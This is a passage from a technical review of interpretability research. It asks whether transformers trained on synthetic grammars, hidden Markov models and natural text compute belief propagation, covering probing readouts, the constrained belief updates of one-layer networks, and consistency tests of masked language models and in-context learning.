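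They generated random grammars with 100, 400 and 800 rules and trained on about 200,000 sentences from each. They measured ambiguity as the entropy of the parse given the sentence, which is zero if only one parse is possible. The F1 scores here are relative to CKY's parse:

| Rules | Entropy of the parse | Transformer F1 | F1 with the same weights in every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.35 | 98.3 | 98.6 |
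| 400 | 3.99 | 87.9 | 89.9 |
| 800 | 9.74 | 74.8 | 79.9 |

Khalighinejad and colleagues conclude that the transformers were not running a CKY-like algorithm. For the largest grammar, the result is not explained by ambiguous sentences with two almost equally probable parses, where a tiny error is enough to select the wrong one. The transformer's parse had a lower log-probability than CKY's, by an average of 0.45 per rule. A sentence of average length has 18 words and uses 35 rules, so the total gap would be about 16. Because the transformer labelled each span independently, some of its parses may have used rules that the grammar doesn't contain. These receive a probability of only about 0.00001, so two of them could account for most of such a gap.

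The result covers one way of training transformers and one way of assembling a parse from their outputs. It is also about the single best parse, whereas BP and inside-outside compute marginals. A network could estimate the probability of every span well and still fail to choose spans that fit together in one parse. Sharing weights between layers improved the results in all three grammars, as one might expect if repeating the same operation helps with the task.

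A network can sometimes reach the optimum despite high ambiguity. Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. A piece of a sentence is locally ambiguous if it has several possible origins, though the rest of the sentence may determine which is correct. A sentence is globally ambiguous if several root symbols remain possible even given the whole sentence. In their random grammars, both kinds depend on a single parameter f, the fraction of all possible pairs and triples of symbols that the rules can produce.

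They trained networks to name the root. Convolutional networks reached the lowest possible loss, calculated with the inside algorithm (the upward half of inside-outside), with f as high as 0.8. The grammars in that test had only two levels of rules. They tested transformers at low ambiguity, where the amount of data needed grew with the number of symbols as their theory predicted. The theory assumes that a network groups pairs and triples of tokens by their correlation with the root. It explains how a network could discover the rules from examples, but not which algorithm the network uses to parse.

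### A parser that appears in stages

In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, Parley (2026) used the same kind of grammar to study transformers during training. The grammar has three levels of rules, eight symbols per level and f = 0.25. Each rule produces two or three symbols, which allows 1,872 tree shapes. The transformers had to predict the last token of a sentence from all the others. The test sentences came only from trees in which every rule produces three symbols, a shape with a probability of about 1 in 8,000 in the training data.

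The loss fell in steps, and Parley calculated the level of each. At first, the network used only the two preceding tokens. If these were certain to belong to the same group of three as the missing token, about two of the eight symbols would be possible, for a loss of ln 2 = 0.69. But the missing token might instead form a pair with the token just before it, and this uncertainty adds 0.75 × ln 2, raising the loss to 1.21. The network later learned to recognise the preceding group of three, which removed most of this uncertainty. In two further steps, the loss fell to that of the inside-outside algorithm restricted to the lowest two levels of rules, and then to that of the full algorithm.

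Linear readouts at four points in training supported this account. At each stage, the hidden symbol the network needed for its new level of accuracy had become readable. In networks with 6 and 12 layers, the symbol nearest the root was readable from about the middle layer. The prediction of the last token then improved gradually over the second half of the network. Parley interprets the first half as the inside pass, which works up the tree, and the second half as the outside pass, which brings the wider context back down.

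Training on a single tree shape produced a different network. Three layers were enough, and after each layer a readout could predict the last token as well as the rules up to that level allow. When the shapes varied, Parley could not get a three-layer network to the optimal loss, even with wider vectors and about ten million training steps. Six layers trained better than four, and 12 did no better than six. Two passes over three levels, at one layer per level, would also need six layers. Zhao and colleagues' construction would need 53 layers for a sentence of 27 tokens, so the trained networks must compute differently.

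This depth profile is evidence for a two-phase computation, but the phases need not involve probabilities. At f = 0.25, the rules usually leave only one possible tree shape once the network has taken the whole sentence into account. All rules of the same length are also equally probable. A parser that only tracked which symbols are possible, and then gave equal probability to each permitted last token, would therefore come close to the same loss. Testing the same networks at higher values of f, where several trees remain possible, would distinguish this parser from inside-outside.

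### Changing a belief inside the network

None of the tree experiments described here altered a supposed message inside a trained network and measured the effect. The closest example is *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), which studies transformers trained on sequences from interacting agents. It locates the network's belief about each agent in the residual stream and replaces it with the belief from a different token sequence. The altered network then predicted the next token of that other sequence almost as well as an unaltered network predicts its own, when both were compared with exact Bayesian updating. Later layers therefore use these beliefs, but the experiment does not test how the network computed them.

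A similar experiment on Garnier-Brun and colleagues' tree could test the steps. After the third layer, their construction stores each half's upward message at all eight positions in that half. If the trained network does the same, replacing the left half's message should change the prediction for a masked leaf on the right by the amount BP gives. It should not change the prediction for a masked leaf on the left, because the fourth layer uses this message only in the right half.

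## Belief states in the activations of transformers trained on hidden Markov models

The readouts in the previous section mostly predicted hidden symbols that the input fully determined. Hidden Markov models allow a finer comparison, because the input usually leaves their hidden states uncertain. Their factor graph is a chain, so the forward algorithm, which is one pass of belief propagation (BP), gives the exact belief state after every token. Researchers can check whether a trained network's activations contain the right probabilities and whether the network computes them the way BP does.

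### Why a good predictor must distinguish belief states

Two histories can imply the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for later ones. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the example of a process that repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. An observer who starts at an unknown point in the cycle and sees 01 knows that the random bit comes next. After 10, the next token is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The next token is therefore 0 with probability 0.5 after either history. But if it is 0, the token after that must be 0 following 010 and 1 following 100.

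A predictor that treated 01 and 10 alike would make wrong predictions one token later. More generally, if the hidden Markov model has no redundant states, any two different belief states assign different probabilities to some future sequence. An optimal predictor must therefore distinguish histories that lead to different belief states.

This requirement applies to the predictor as a whole. A recurrent network carries only its current state forward, so that state must contain the full belief. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens, and Shai and colleagues call the implication for transformers "much less obvious". They hypothesize that the information is present somewhere across the layers at each position. It need not be linear. They cite a transformer with hand-set weights that predicts one of their test processes perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

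Nor does the requirement specify a method, since every exact method distinguishes the same histories.

### The Mess3 process

Most experiments in this area use a process called Mess3. It has three hidden states, here named A, B and C after the tokens they are most likely to emit. At each step, the process moves to each of the other two states with probability x and stays where it is with probability 1 − 2x. It then emits the new state's own token with probability α, and each of the other two tokens with probability (1 − α)/2.

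The exact update first accounts for the transition, which changes a state's probability from p to x + (1 − 3x)·p. Bayes' rule then multiplies each state's probability by the probability that the state emits the observed token, and rescales the results to sum to 1. With x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the probability of state A starts at 0.333 and rises to 0.600 after one A token. The next transition lowers it to 0.480, and a second A token raises it to 0.735. It never exceeds 0.818, however many A tokens follow, because the process may have just changed state.

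Three probabilities that sum to one define a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each token moves this point by one of three rules, each of which maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy nearer one corner. Repeating the rules produces copies within copies, so the possible beliefs form a fractal. Shai and colleagues call the arrangement of these points the belief state geometry.

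### A linear readout of the fractal

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with one attention head per layer and a 64-dimensional residual stream on Mess3 sequences with x = 0.05 and α = 0.85. They ran it on every input of up to ten tokens and fitted a linear map from the final residual stream to the exact belief state. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal in fine detail, with a mean squared error of 0.0004, or a typical error of about 0.02.

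Two controls showed that the fractal was not simply an artifact of fitting a flexible map. When Shai and colleagues fitted the map on 20% of the inputs, the other 80% still showed the fractal, with a similar error. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the best linear map sent every activation to the centre of the triangle. During training, the fractal emerged gradually, and the map's error fell along with the prediction loss.

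Mess3 has one important weakness as a test. With these settings, the probability that the next token is A equals 0.114 + 0.659·p, where p is the probability that the belief state assigns to state A. The belief and the next-token prediction are therefore linear functions of each other, so a readout taken just before the output can't show whether the network stores a belief about the hidden state or only its prediction.

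A second process avoids this problem. It repeatedly emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. A linear map recovered the beliefs from all the layers together, but not from the final layer or any other single layer. The distances between the recovered points matched the distances between the exact beliefs (R² = 0.95) far better than they matched the distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The activations therefore contained information that the network would need only for later tokens.

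Both experiments show that belief states can be read from the network's activations. Shai and colleagues state that they did not test whether the network uses these beliefs for Bayesian updating. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) makes the same point about the Mess3 readout and tests the readout by intervening on the same trained network.

### Readable beliefs without training

A good readout does not always depend on training. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained two-layer transformers on processes with four hidden states and six tokens. In three versions, the tokens revealed the hidden state to different degrees. Linear readouts predicted the exact beliefs from the trained network, from an untrained network with the same design, and from a plain list of the last four tokens. The table gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the exact beliefs, where lower is better:

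| How clearly tokens reveal the state | Trained network | Untrained network | Last four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
| Moderately | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| Barely | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

Training made almost no difference, and the list of tokens did best throughout. In processes like these, the belief depends mostly on a few recent tokens, and even random weights preserve information about them. The comparison may understate what training can do, because each network stopped training once its loss was within 0.02 nats per token of the optimum.

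*Beliefs in feedback* found a clearer benefit from longer training. In one of its experiments, a linear readout explained at least 83% of the variance in the beliefs before the transformer was trained and at least 99.8% afterward. Because a readout from an untrained transformer already explains so much of the variance, the informative measure is how much training improves on that baseline.

### Adding corrections instead of multiplying evidence

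A one-layer transformer can't run the forward algorithm, which computes each belief from the previous one. A position's belief is complete only after the layer's attention step, and there is no later attention step to pass it to the next position. Attention can only collect a separate contribution from each token.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what such a network can do instead. Write S_d for the hidden state at position d, z_s for the token at an earlier or equal position s, and π for the belief before any tokens, which is 1/3 for each state. Their constrained update is

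constrained belief at d = π + Σ_{s≤d} [ P(S_d | z_s) − π ]

Each bracket is the change that one token would make to the baseline if it were the only token observed. It comes from running BP exactly on a chain with a single piece of evidence. The update departs from BP by adding these changes across tokens, whereas Bayes' rule multiplies the evidence.

For Mess3, the brackets have a simple form. A transition changes p to x + (1 − 3x)·p, which multiplies the difference between p and 1/3 by 1 − 3x. A token's correction therefore shrinks by that factor at every step:

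P(S_d | z_s) − π = (1 − 3x)^(d−s) · [ P(S_s | z_s) − π ]

With x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the latest A adds 0.600 − 0.333 = 0.267 to the belief in state A. An A one position earlier adds 0.55 × 0.267 = 0.147, and an A two positions earlier adds 0.081. (Piotrowski and colleagues also use a shorter formula that gives 0.522 instead of 0.600 for a single token. For Mess3 this changes only the overall scale of the corrections, which the linear map from activations to beliefs can absorb.)

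The two updates give these beliefs in state A:

| Tokens, latest last | Exact belief | Constrained belief |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| AA | 0.735 | 0.747 |
| AAA | 0.788 | 0.827 |
| A long run of As | 0.818 | 0.926 |
| AB | 0.316 | 0.347 |
| AAAB | 0.412 | 0.472 |

Under Bayes' rule, a token's effect on the belief depends on the other tokens. An A in the previous position raises the belief in state A by 0.135 if the current token is A, and by 0.116 if it is B. The constrained update raises it by 0.147 in both cases.

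The methods nearly agree when each token carries little evidence. With α = 0.4, the exact belief after AA is 0.439 and the constrained belief is 0.437. When tokens are very informative, the constrained belief may not be a probability distribution. With the settings that Shai and colleagues used, the constrained belief in state A after AA is 1.29, while the exact belief is 0.975. A network can still store 1.29 as part of a vector, but a later step has to correct it.

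### Predicting the attention layer's weights

An attention head computes Σ_s A_{d,s}·v_s, where A_{d,s} is the attention weight from position d to position s and v_s is the vector that position s contributes. The constrained update has the same form, so matching the two term by term gives predictions about the weights.

Because the corrections shrink by a factor of 1 − 3x per step, attention to a given token must shrink by the same factor with each position of distance. For x = 0.15, the factor is 0.55, so a token's weight falls to 30% of its value after two steps and to 5% after five. The token's identity affects only the direction of v_s, not the attention weight. All the value vectors for one token should therefore be parallel, and the vectors for the three tokens should point towards the three corners of a triangle.

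Attention weights must also sum to one at every position, which affects the lengths of the value vectors. For x = 0.15, the simplest pattern that fits gives these weights:

| Current position | Weight on token 1 | Weight on token 2 | Weight on token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | – |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The first token receives an attention weight of 0.55 one step after it appears, while the second receives 0.25 one step after it appears. The first token's value vector must therefore be about 2.2 times shorter than the others for its correction to be the right size. Attention supplies the whole correction in this pattern, so the token's starting vector in the residual stream contributes nothing to it.

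The trained networks largely matched these predictions. Piotrowski and colleagues trained one-layer transformers with 64 numbers per position on many versions of Mess3 and recorded the activations for every sequence of up to ten tokens. Attention depended mainly on distance and decayed at the predicted rate. The value vectors formed three clusters at the corners of a triangle, and those at the first position were shorter. The starting vectors lay near the origin. The theory gave the wrong sign for the starting vectors at the first two positions, and Piotrowski and colleagues could not explain why.

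They had noticed the decay in trained networks before they derived it, so they did not predict it. But the derivation also implies that one attention head should fail when x is above 1/3. At x = 0.5, the process always leaves its current state, so evidence for state A at one step is evidence against it at the next. The corrections then have factors of 1, −0.5, 0.25 and so on, which one head can't produce because attention weights can't be negative.

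Networks with one head indeed predicted less well in this case and reproduced only part of the belief geometry. Networks with two heads solved the problem by using one head for tokens at even distances and the other for tokens at odd distances. The two heads' value vectors pointed in opposite directions.

### What the MLP has to correct

After attention, the activations form a fractal that differs from the fractal of exact beliefs. The constrained update explains its shape, because each new token shrinks the existing pattern to 0.55 times its size and shifts it towards one of three corners. A factor of 0.5 would produce the Sierpinski triangle. The predicted pattern closely matched the activations for α between 0.2 and 0.6, and the match gradually worsened outside that range.

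The MLP then maps this pattern approximately onto the exact beliefs, and the network's predictions are close to optimal. For a long run of As, for example, the MLP has to reduce a belief of 0.926 to 0.818. Piotrowski and colleagues describe the MLP as stretching and compressing different regions of the triangle, but give no equation for this.

To output the exact beliefs, the MLP would need either a very steep function of the constrained beliefs or some further information, such as a separate record of the latest token. The constrained beliefs in states A and B are 0.472 and 0.464 after AAAB, and 0.464 and 0.472 after BBBA, so the two points almost coincide. They also put the two states in the wrong order, since the exact beliefs are 0.412 and 0.441 after AAAB and the reverse after BBBA. However, treating the two points as the same would change next-token probabilities by only about 0.003.

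This is the most precise account of a trained transformer's inference on such data. It specifies a map from activations to beliefs, an update and a schedule, and it connects them to individual weights. It describes a partial mechanism match, but for an algorithm other than BP. The network never passes a belief from one position to the next. It adds evidence where BP multiplies it, and a nonlinear correction then brings the result close to the correct posterior. Someone who examined only the final layer would find accurate beliefs and might wrongly conclude that the network ran the forward algorithm.

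Piotrowski and colleagues report no interventions. The attention step hardly needs one, because an attention head adds its value vectors by design, but an intervention could show whether the MLP relies on the constrained beliefs or on other information in the residual stream. In the network with x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the two largest directions of variation accounted for 89% of the variance after attention and 77% after the MLP, so some of the variation lies outside a single plane at both stages.

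### Storing independent parts separately

When a process has several hidden parts, a network could store its beliefs as one joint distribution or as a separate distribution for each part. If two hidden variables are independent given the tokens, and they equal 1 with probabilities 0.8 and 0.7, those two numbers determine all four entries of the joint distribution. With five parts of three states each, the joint distribution varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate distributions need only 5 × 2 = 10.

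Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested which version transformers learn. (Their "factors" are hidden parts of the process, not the factors of a factor graph.) The team ran three Mess3 processes in parallel with two processes of a related type, whose three-dimensional hidden state need not be a probability distribution. Each token encoded five symbols, one from each process. The network received only these 432 arbitrary tokens and a start marker, with no sign that the tokens had parts.

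Accounting for 95% of the variance in the activations took about 100 dimensions before training and 11 after. Theory predicts 10 for separate beliefs and 135 for the joint distribution. Linear readouts recovered all five sets of beliefs, which occupied nearly perpendicular directions in the residual stream. The separation began in the token embeddings, before any attention or MLP. The network stored the beliefs separately even though its residual stream, with 480 dimensions, had ample room for the joint distribution.

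The output layer may contribute to this preference. The probability of a token is the product of the probabilities of its five symbols, so its logarithm is a sum. The scores entering the final softmax therefore need to vary in only 12 dimensions, two for each Mess3 process and three for each of the others. In these processes, each part's belief also corresponds exactly to a prediction for its next symbol, so, as with Mess3 alone, the experiment can't distinguish storing beliefs from storing predictions.

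### When independence fails

To test the preference further, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues replaced each token with a random one with probability ε. An observer can't tell which tokens are random, so its beliefs about the parts are no longer independent. Suppose two hidden variables are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a genuine token reports each correctly with probability 0.9. If half of all tokens are random, then after a token that reports two 1s, each variable has a 0.70 probability of being 1. Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.49 for both being 1, but the correct value is 0.53, because the two reports are either both genuine or both random.

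At every tested value of ε, the networks reduced their activations to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. The activations stayed at about 10 dimensions when ε was small, but when it was larger, the networks slowly added dimensions and predicted more accurately. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues interpret this as a built-in bias towards separate storage, even when it makes predictions somewhat less accurate.

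Another explanation is that networks tend to learn the strongest patterns first, as they did with the levels of the trees in the previous section. The links between the parts are weaker than the patterns within each part, so a network would learn them late even if it had no preference for keeping the parts separate.

Hiding tokens can also make the parts statistically dependent. *Beliefs in feedback* studied transformers trained on two interacting agents, each of which received the other's symbol as input. When the network received both agents' symbols, 8 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the beliefs computed by exact inference. When one agent's symbols were missing, this took about 22 dimensions, because the agents' hidden states were no longer independent given the visible tokens. The trained networks used more dimensions than exact inference required, but their number also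 rose in all ten comparisons, from an average of 16 to about 27.

Separate beliefs can take up far fewer dimensions than joint beliefs when all the symbols are visible. In a game of telephone with five agents, the joint beliefs occupy a space of 59,048 dimensions, compared with 40 for separate beliefs. Accounting for 95% of the variance takes 124 dimensions for the exact joint beliefs, about 11 times as many as for separate beliefs. The trained networks' activations needed the same number of dimensions as separate beliefs, to within one, to reach that 95%.

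### Replacing one agent's belief

*Beliefs in feedback* replaces one agent's belief in the activations and leaves the other's unchanged. The replacement relies on an estimate of how the activations vary with each agent's belief. If it works, the model's output should match the exact prediction for the new pair of beliefs.

In the main experiment, the edit moved the network's prediction about 98% of the way to the target. When the edit was partial, the output followed the exact prediction for a mixture of the old and new beliefs. The network had therefore learned a general relationship between beliefs and predictions rather than memorising the cases in its training data.

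The method did not work on every process. In two loops that included a simple two-state source, the edits moved the prediction between 69% and 90% of the way to the target in three cases. In the fourth, they moved it further from the target, for unknown reasons.

The directions that worked best for editing differed greatly from those that worked best for reading, with an average overlap of only 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. This can happen, for example, if one activation equals 10 times the belief plus unrelated variation, and another equals exactly 0.01 times the belief. A linear readout will use the second because it is noiseless, but the network's output may depend entirely on the first. Even an almost perfect readout may therefore use a direction that has no effect on the network's output. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports a more extreme case in the language model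 OLMo-2-1B, where a belief can be read but even replacing the whole residual vector fails to produce the expected change.

The edits were made after the last layer, where only a normalisation step and the output matrix remained, so they tested how the network turns a belief into a prediction. A researcher could test how the network updates a belief by editing the belief at one position and measuring the effect at later positions. If the network runs the forward algorithm, the later beliefs would change as Bayes' rule requires. Editing the final activations of a one-layer network, however, would change nothing at later positions.

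### Separate beliefs and factor graphs

Separate storage of beliefs is weak evidence that the network contains a factor graph. In the experiment with five independent processes, the factor graph consists of five disconnected chains once the tokens are known, and BP sends no messages between disconnected chains. The separate beliefs reflect this lack of connections, so they can't be evidence that messages pass between the chains. Within each chain, the network might use BP, the constrained update or another method.

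Separate beliefs about each process do not identify the graph either. In another experiment, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues let each process depend on the symbols of the processes before it. This added connections to the graph, but transformers again stored the beliefs separately, as the theory predicts. The symbols that link the processes can be read from the token, so the hidden states are still independent once the tokens are known.

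*Beliefs in feedback* shows that the difficulty is general by proving that any process that produces pairs of symbols can be described as two agents interacting in a loop. The proof factors the probability of each pair into the probability of one symbol given the past and the probability of the other given the past and that symbol. Each agent produces one of the two symbols. Because either symbol can come first, the same data can have several such descriptions.

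The fact that a process can be described in terms of separate agents is therefore no evidence about the data or the network. Such a description is testable only if its parts are small enough to imply a reduction in dimensions, as they were in the telephone experiment. Even then, the same process may have more than one compact description, and it is unclear which one a transformer would learn.

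## Evidence from language models trained on natural text

Researchers could compute exact posteriors for every input from artificial trees and hidden Markov models, but they can't do this for natural text because it comes with no factor graph. They can test only what the graphical description implies, for example that a model's predictions about different words all follow from one joint distribution, or that evidence in a prompt combines as Bayes' rule requires.

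### BERT as a Markov random field

Wang and Cho (2019), in *BERT has a Mouth, and It Must Speak*, claimed that BERT, which predicts masked words from the text on both sides, is a Markov random field. This is another name for an undirected graphical model. Their graph connects every token to every other, and its joint distribution is

p(X) = (1/Z) · φ₁(X) · φ₂(X) · … · φ_T(X)

φ_t is the exponential of the score that BERT gives to the actual token at position t when that token is masked. Wang and Cho took BERT's softmax prediction at position t to be this model's conditional probability of x_t given the other tokens. That would justify Gibbs sampling, which generates text by repeatedly masking a random position and drawing a new token from BERT's prediction.

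In *BERT has a Mouth and must Speak*, Cho later retracted the claim. Token x_t affects φ_t, but it is also part of the input when BERT predicts every other token, so changing it changes the other factors too.

For example, suppose a sentence has two tokens, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, that agree 80% of the time, and BERT has learned this perfectly. With BERT's probabilities as the factors, each state in which the tokens agree has weight 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and each state in which they differ has weight 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. In the resulting Markov random field, the tokens agree with probability 0.64/0.68 ≈ 0.94 rather than 0.8, because the construction counts the connection between them twice.

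The sampling procedure still produced readable text. Human judges gave sentences from BERT's smaller version an average of 2.65 on a four-point fluency scale, compared with 2.80 for the first GPT model. But Cho's correction does not address the more basic problem that BERT's predictions may not be derivable from any joint distribution.

### When conditional probabilities contradict each other

Suppose a model gives x = 1 a probability of 0.8 when y = 1 and 0.2 when y = 0. The odds are 4 and 0.25, so their ratio is 16. The same model gives y = 1 a probability of 0.6 when x = 1 and 0.4 when x = 0, for an odds ratio of 2.25. In any joint distribution with no zero entries, both ratios must equal

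p(1,1) · p(0,0) / ( p(1,0) · p(0,1) )

No joint distribution can have both odds ratios. In the spin notation, the odds ratio is e^(4J), so one pair of predictions implies a coupling of 0.69 and the other implies 0.20, but J_ij must equal J_ji.

Sampling from these predictions gives results that depend on which variable was redrawn last. The variables agree 80% of the time just after x is redrawn and 60% of the time just after y is redrawn. Choosing at random which one to redraw leads to a stable distribution with 70% agreement, but its conditional probabilities match neither set of predictions. *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* (2022) therefore treats BERT as a dependency network, a collection of separately estimated conditionals that need not be consistent.

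Young, Chen and You (2023), in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models*, explain the problem by counting free parameters. A joint distribution over L tokens from a vocabulary of V words has V^L − 1, while the conditional distributions that predict each token from all the others have L·(V^L − V^(L−1)) in total. For two binary tokens, the joint distribution has three free parameters and the conditionals have four. The conditionals are consistent with a joint distribution only if their two odds ratios are equal.

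Young and colleagues measured violations of this constraint in RoBERTa, a better-trained relative of BERT. Each test used four word pairs that fit one context, such as "brown cats", "brown dogs", "white cats" and "white dogs". Seven of the eight conditional probabilities determine what the eighth must be for the constraint to hold. Over 7,431 such sets, the natural logarithm of the model's value differed from that of the required value by an average of 0.836 for the smaller RoBERTa and 0.792 for the larger. A difference of 0.8 means one probability is 2.2 times the other. The difference in the binary example is 1.96. Young and colleagues describe their automatic choice of word pairs as somewhat unprincipled, so other choices could give different averages.

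Inconsistencies also change a model's answers. UL2-20B, a model with 20 billion parameters, can predict the same answer under different masking patterns, with the other masked tokens supplied as the start of its output. On the multiple-choice questions of the MMLU benchmark, two patterns led to different answers 14% of the time on average. Choosing the most confident prediction among several patterns often improved accuracy.

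### Building a joint distribution from BERT

Torroba Hennigen and Kim (2023), in *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models*, tested several ways to turn BERT's predictions into a joint distribution over two masked tokens. They used 1,000 examples from each of two English datasets, SNLI and XSUM. These are the perplexities for neighbouring tokens, where lower is better:

| Method | BERT base, SNLI | BERT base, XSUM | BERT large, SNLI | BERT large, XSUM |
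|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the tokens as independent | 74.7 | 39.3 | 104.1 | 103.9 |
| Markov random field from scores | 13,568 | 2,210 | 8,537 | 1,328 |
| Markov random field from probabilities | 126.1 | 47.6 | 93.3 | 36.7 |
| Besag's formula | 589 | 174 | 458 | 164 |
| Closest joint distribution | 21.6 | 8.4 | 15.6 | 6.6 |

Wang and Cho's formula, which uses raw scores, did far worse than treating the tokens as independent. Besag's formula recovers the true joint distribution whenever the conditionals are compatible, but the distribution it produced from BERT's conditionals had clearly different conditionals, which suggests that BERT's are incompatible.

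The last method searches for the joint distribution whose conditionals come closest to BERT's. On SNLI, this distribution even predicted a single token from its neighbour and the rest of the text better than BERT did (a perplexity of 13.3 compared with 13.8 for the smaller model), though it did slightly worse on XSUM. Some of BERT's inconsistency is therefore error that a joint distribution can correct.

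These results rule out exact inference in any fixed graph where only the evidence changes, because its answers would all fit one joint distribution. They don't rule out loopy belief propagation (BP), because its beliefs can also contradict one another, as in the earlier triangle, where no joint distribution matched the pairwise beliefs.

### Left-to-right and any-order models

A model that predicts only the next token always passes the compatibility test, because multiplying its predictions from left to right gives exactly one joint distribution, even if its weights are random. Passing is therefore no evidence for a factor graph with any particular structure, since a single factor over the entire text could represent the same distribution.

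The problem returns when a model can fill in tokens in any order, as masked diffusion language models do. Kim (2026), in *Path-Dependent Denoising*, measures the inconsistency between two positions with the quantity

log[ q(a) · q(b given a) ] − log[ q(b) · q(a given b) ]

where q is the model's prediction, a is the token at one position and b is the token at the other. In the binary example, if the model gives each variable a probability of 0.5 before seeing the other, filling in x first gives (1,1) a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Starting with y gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the quantity is log(0.3/0.4) = −0.29.

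Kim proves that all orders agree on a block of text exactly when this quantity is zero at every step within it. A perfectly trained model would meet this condition, but ordinary training gives no reason to expect a model to meet it exactly. The paper reports no measurements. *DUEL* (2026) makes the related point that, during generation, the same trained network defines a different distribution for each rule that chooses which tokens to fill in next. Any question about which factor graph describes such a network must therefore specify the rule.

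### The martingale test of in-context learning

Language models can pick up a pattern from examples in a prompt without changing their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, and many have suggested that it is approximately Bayesian inference about a hidden task. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested one consequence of this hypothesis for data whose order carries no information, such as repeated coin flips.

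The consequence is the martingale property. If a model generates some further flips itself, its average prediction after them should equal its prediction before them, because the generated flips add no new information about the coin. Take a Bayesian observer who considers all biases of a coin equally likely at first and then sees 15 heads in 50 flips. The probability of heads on the next flip is 16/52 = 0.308. If the observer imagines that flip, the probability for the one after it becomes 17/53 after a head and 16/53 after a tail. The average of the two, weighted by the probabilities of heads and tails, is again 0.308.

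Falck and colleagues gave models sequences of coin flips, numbers from a Gaussian distribution, or short text records of patients' symptoms and diseases. They let the models continue each sequence many times and compared statistics of the continuations with those of a Bayesian reference model:

| Data | Observed items | Generated items | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 50 | 25 | Most models within the Bayesian range; GPT-4 outside it for two of three biases |
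| Coin flips | 50 | 100 | More frequent violations |
| Gaussian numbers with mean −1 | 100 | 50 | Clear violations in every model except GPT-3.5 |
| Patient records | 80 | 40 | Violations in both models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

The other models were Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and two sizes of GPT-3. A Bayesian observer's uncertainty about the coin's bias should also shrink at a known rate as the observer sees more flips. Uncertainty shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and at close to the right rate in Mistral and the larger GPT-3.

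Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. This is convincing if the Bayesian model is assumed to treat every sequence as independent draws from one source, but a Bayesian model of web text might not make this assumption. Lists on the web end, change topic or contain a second list, and a Bayesian model that allowed for this could correctly violate the martingale property. Long continuations also give small faults more chances to appear. A model with a 1% chance of losing the pattern at each step would lose it in 22% of 25-item continuations and 63% of 100-item ones. Falck and colleagues recognise this risk and rely mainly on short continuations. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not carry over to current ones.

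Passing the test would not show that a model runs BP. The Bayesian answer for the coin depends only on the number of heads and the number of flips. An attention head that weights all flips equally computes the fraction of heads, and a later layer could turn this into the right probability without passing messages between random variables.

### Prompts and steering as shifts in log-odds

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, model the two standard ways of changing a language model's behaviour without retraining it: putting examples in the prompt, and activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the hidden activations. Their vector is the average activation on one set of prompts minus the average on a contrasting set.

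Their formula for a model's belief in a concept, such as a particular persona, is

log-odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

Here m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, b is the log-odds with no steering and no examples, and a, γ and α are further numbers fitted to the data. Behaviour switches when the log-odds cross zero. For instance, with b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the switch comes after 16 examples. Steering that adds 1 to the log-odds lowers this to 9, and steering that subtracts 1 raises it to 25.

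The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and five personas, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. Each persona had 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether the model would make a given statement, and prompts contained up to 128 answered examples. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula on some steering strengths and predicted behaviour at others. Predicted and actual probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98. High correlations are easier to reach when every curve rises from near 0 to near 1, so predicting the switch points is a harder test. The correlation between predicted and actual switch points was 0.97.

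The formula holds only for moderate steering, and it fits average behaviour better than individual responses. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and in some models, such as Phi-4-mini, it had no clear effect.

BP at a single binary variable adds independent evidence on the log-odds scale, but so does a direct application of Bayes' rule, and so does any network whose output score is a weighted sum of the same quantities. In the graph implied by the formula, all the evidence is attached directly to one hidden variable, so no message has to pass through another variable to reach it. Bigelow and colleagues leave open which algorithm produces the behaviour.

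The exponent also departs from the simplest Bayesian model, in which α is zero and every independent example adds the same amount to the log-odds. With α = 0.5 in the case above, the first example adds 1 and the hundredth adds 0.05. Bigelow and colleagues include this discount because earlier experiments showed that language models learn from prompts at a diminishing rate.

### Belief geometry in pretrained models

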